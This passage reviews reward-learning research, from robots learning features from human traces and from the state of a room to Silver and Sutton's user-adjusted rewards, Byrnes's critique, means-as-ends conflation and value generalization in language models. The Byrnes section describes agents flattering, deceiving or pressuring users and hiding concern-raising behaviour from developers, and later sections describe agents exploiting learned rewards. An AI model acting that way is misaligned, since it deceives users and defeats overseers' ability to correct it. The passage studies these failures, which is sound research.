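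Bobu and colleagues tested the teaching step with 12 people, 11 of them men and all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, they used a cursor to move a simulated arm. After some practice, each participant gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and distance from a person, which required more space in front of the person than at the side. The learned features were far more accurate than an untrained network (p < 0.0001). They were not significantly less accurate than features taught by experts (p = 0.096), but a study with 12 participants could easily have missed a moderate difference.

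The team also used the participants' features to learn complete rewards, and experts gave the corrections that set the weights. These rewards were more accurate than those a standard method learned from whole demonstrations of the task (p < 0.0001), even though experts had given those demonstrations on the real arm. A demonstration has to convey both which features matter and how they trade off, while a trace isolates one feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a later paper, extends the method to cases where people teach the features first and the reward afterwards.

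This method works only if somebody is present, sees the cup pass over the laptop and understands what bothers them about it. The study did not test whether people can identify what bothers them, because the researchers told participants which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. The robot also needs the laptop's position as an input. The arm in these experiments received the positions of all the objects in the scene. Without them, the same traces could only have taught it to avoid one part of the table, and it would have kept avoiding that part after somebody moved the laptop.

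Even a person who knows what is wrong may send an ambiguous signal. Pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop may also bring the arm closer to a person or lower the cup it is carrying. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that people change the scene instead of correcting the robot's motion. If the person moves the laptop out from under the arm and nothing else changes, only the laptop can explain the edit. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about, such as the laptop or the person nearby, before asking for demonstrations. People might then not have to diagnose the fault themselves, but the robot can ask only about features it can already name.

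### Learning from how people have left the world

People also leave evidence of their preferences when they are not trying to teach anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that a robot usually begins work in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. In their example, a robot is rewarded only for reaching the other side of a room, and a fragile vase is in the way. People have been using the room, so if they didn't care about the vase, someone would probably have broken it by now. The intact vase therefore suggests that they have been walking around it on purpose.

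A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that people care about the vase and that they don't. People who care always walk around it, while people who don't have a 20% chance of breaking it each time they cross the room. After ten crossings, the vase would survive indifference with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The probability that people care, given that the vase is intact, is then

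1 / (1 + 0.11) = 0.90

After a single crossing, it would be only 0.56. The robot therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how long people have been in the room.

The algorithm that Shah and colleagues propose works the same way but considers many possible rewards at once. For each one, it simulates what people pursuing that reward would have done in the past and estimates how likely they would have been to leave the world as the robot finds it. Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. Unlike a simple ban on side effects, it can recognise changes people want. For example, if the state of the world suggests that people have been using up batteries to run a toy train, the robot can infer that it may do so too.

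The method makes demanding assumptions, since the robot needs a good model of how the world works, a list of features that includes the vase, an idea of what the room might have looked like earlier, and a model of people as fairly competent at pursuing their goals. A vase in a corner where nobody walks would survive whether or not anyone cared about it, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact. In one of the grid worlds, the robot broke a vase for this reason.

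The need for an accurate world model is a particular problem for self-taught systems. A delivery robot rewarded only for deliveries may learn a model in which crushed flowers spring back up, since this error doesn't affect any of its predicted rewards. Under that model, the flowers would be standing whether people avoided them or trampled them every day, so the robot's estimate of the probability that people care about them would stay at one half, however many years it simulated. The robot would therefore miss the evidence that people care about the flowers because of the same omission that makes it dangerous.

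Unusually, this method doesn't require any user to notice a fault. The people in the room only had to notice the vase as they walked past it. However, a designer has to anticipate that vases or flowers might matter, because the robot needs an input for them and a correct model of what happens to them. The method also treats whatever people have left alone as something they may value, so it could wrongly infer that people prefer a lamp broken when nobody has had time to repair it.

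### A reward that users adjust

Silver and Sutton propose a more general design in "Era of Experience". A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and computes the reward by combining measured signals to suit the user's goal. The signals might include heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps for someone who wants to get fitter, or exam results for someone learning Spanish. The agent learns to maximise this reward. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts which signals count towards the reward and by how much. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to be enough to guide a large amount of learning from experience.

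Suppose a fitness assistant starts with a reward of 1 for every thousand extra steps and nothing for sleep. It persuades its user to run at five in the morning, and the user becomes exhausted and complains. The network can then reduce the reward for steps and add a reward for sleep. This corrects an imbalance that no one had foreseen and requires the user only to notice that they are tired.

Suppose the early runs leave the user too sleepy to see friends in the evening, and no signal measures time with friends. The user reports dissatisfaction that no combination of steps, sleep and heart rate explains. The network may wrongly attribute it to whichever signal happened to change that week. The same problem arises when someone pushes the arm of the robot with the coffee cup, and a similar test for unexplained feedback might help here. Users can also report only what they notice, so if the assistant's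 advice slowly damages their knees, the complaint may come years late. People other than the user cannot give feedback.

Silver and Sutton discuss what happens when a reward is wrong, using the thought experiment of an AI system that makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that point, much as people revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming them. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

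Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this plan would fail with very capable agents. An agent rewarded when its user reports being satisfied has as much reason to flatter, deceive or pressure the user into saying so as it has to satisfy them. If signs of human concern would lead to a less favourable reward, the agent also has a reason to prevent people from becoming concerned or acting on it. Developers can fix such behaviour while they can still see it and the agent can't stop them. Byrnes expects that approach to fail once an agent can hide what it is doing, and failures at that stage could be catastrophic.

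Byrnes also argues that people have misleading intuitions about agents that learn mainly by trial and error. Rewarding a person for being helpful usually works, partly because most people already care about others. Language models often seem considerate because they have learned from human writing. A trial-and-error learner has neither source of consideration, so Byrnes expects it to treat people with callous indifference unless its reward gives it a reason not to. He thinks the problem may be solvable, and he is looking for a solution by studying how the human brain produces social motives.

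The paperclip passage in "Era of Experience" partly answers this by describing how the agent could be corrected step by step. Silver and Sutton also point out that an agent acting in the physical world can learn only as fast as events unfold, which gives people more time to react. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, repeatedly updating an incomplete goal also works if the robot moves slowly and does not interfere with the updates. Byrnes objects that a capable agent would interfere. The fitness assistant has little power to deceive anyone and may well be safe under this design, but the two sides disagree about whether its successors would be. Neither side offers an experiment that could settle this.

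### When feedback rewards the means

Adjusting a reward with human feedback can also introduce an error even if the agent never deceives anyone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant can't tell from this choice alone whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, it should cook more vegetables, but if she is thinking of her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

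People often choose what they expect to lead to something good. A learning method that treats each choice as a sign of immediate enjoyment will therefore assign reward to the means to a goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that in some environments this leads to the worst possible behaviour, rather than merely encouraging an agent to work towards the goal as a person would.

The example has three states. The common state gives no reward, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state, the means, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

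If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the agent heading for the goal. By the learned reward, moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there forever. By the true reward, it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

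To state this generally, let r be the true reward and V the value of each state, which includes the reward people expect later. A learned reward conflates the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V

for some β above 0 and up to 1. (This β is unrelated to the one in the robot's test.) The theorem says that however small β is, the best policy under the learned reward stays in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε small enough.

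A second theorem shows how a standard method can produce the error. In this method, people choose which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer, and a reward is fitted as if they had judged only what happens in the clips. Suppose that people also consider where each clip is heading. If each clip shows a single step from the same starting state, the method recovers V itself, apart from a constant, even with unlimited data. Longer clips give a mixture of r and V, which can still cause the failure.

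Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists often start by asking these patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. If the AI's reward comes from choices between transcripts of professional sessions, it might keep asking patients to resist for only a minute, because a cured patient stops coming and provides no further reward.

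The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real cases. They consider an environment vulnerable when the states people really want are hard to revisit often, and some states that lead towards them are easy to repeat but worth little in themselves. If the goal is as easy to repeat as the step before it, a small reward for the step does much less damage.

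These conditions help in judging the design in "Era of Experience". Its use of measured outcomes offers some protection, since an exam result is closer to what a Spanish learner wants than a teacher's approval of each exercise. But a step count measures a means to fitness, and a user's satisfaction after a gym session may express hope more than any benefit so far. To keep the reward from overvaluing a means, someone has to ask what each choice was for. A developer who instead waits for visible symptoms has to notice that the agent is stuck, fix that one case, and then watch for the next overvalued means.

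### Predicting how one value affects others

Correcting a system in one respect can also change it in others that nobody was checking. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the AI company Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, and trained models to follow one value at a time. They then presented each model with situations in which two values conflicted and measured how its support for each of the 66 had changed.

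The score is the change in how often a model acts on a value, as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A model that acted on a value in 60% of the relevant situations before training scores 0.5 if it does so in 80% afterward, which is half the possible gain, and −0.5 if it does so in 30%, which is half the possible loss.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these scores without training on each value. One method compared a model's activations when it gave answers supporting a value with its activations when it gave answers opposing it. The difference gives each value a direction in the network, and values with similar directions count as similar. The best activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes, compared with 0.05 for comparing written descriptions of the values. Two values can therefore have similar descriptions and still respond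 differently to training, so reading a list of intended values is a poor way to foresee side effects.

A developer might use this method to anticipate losses. If training for warmth seems likely to weaken honesty, for example, the developer can test honesty more carefully or add examples of it. With a correlation of 0.45, the predictions would still miss many effects. The models had also learned from human text, so the study does not show whether the method would work on a system trained without such text.

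The method is much less useful for finding a value that nobody has thought of. Each direction comes from examples of answers that support or oppose a named value, so someone has to name the value first. Even then, there may be too few examples. Liu and colleagues searched public collections of human and AI-generated preferences and found enough training examples for only 49 of the 66 values on the list.
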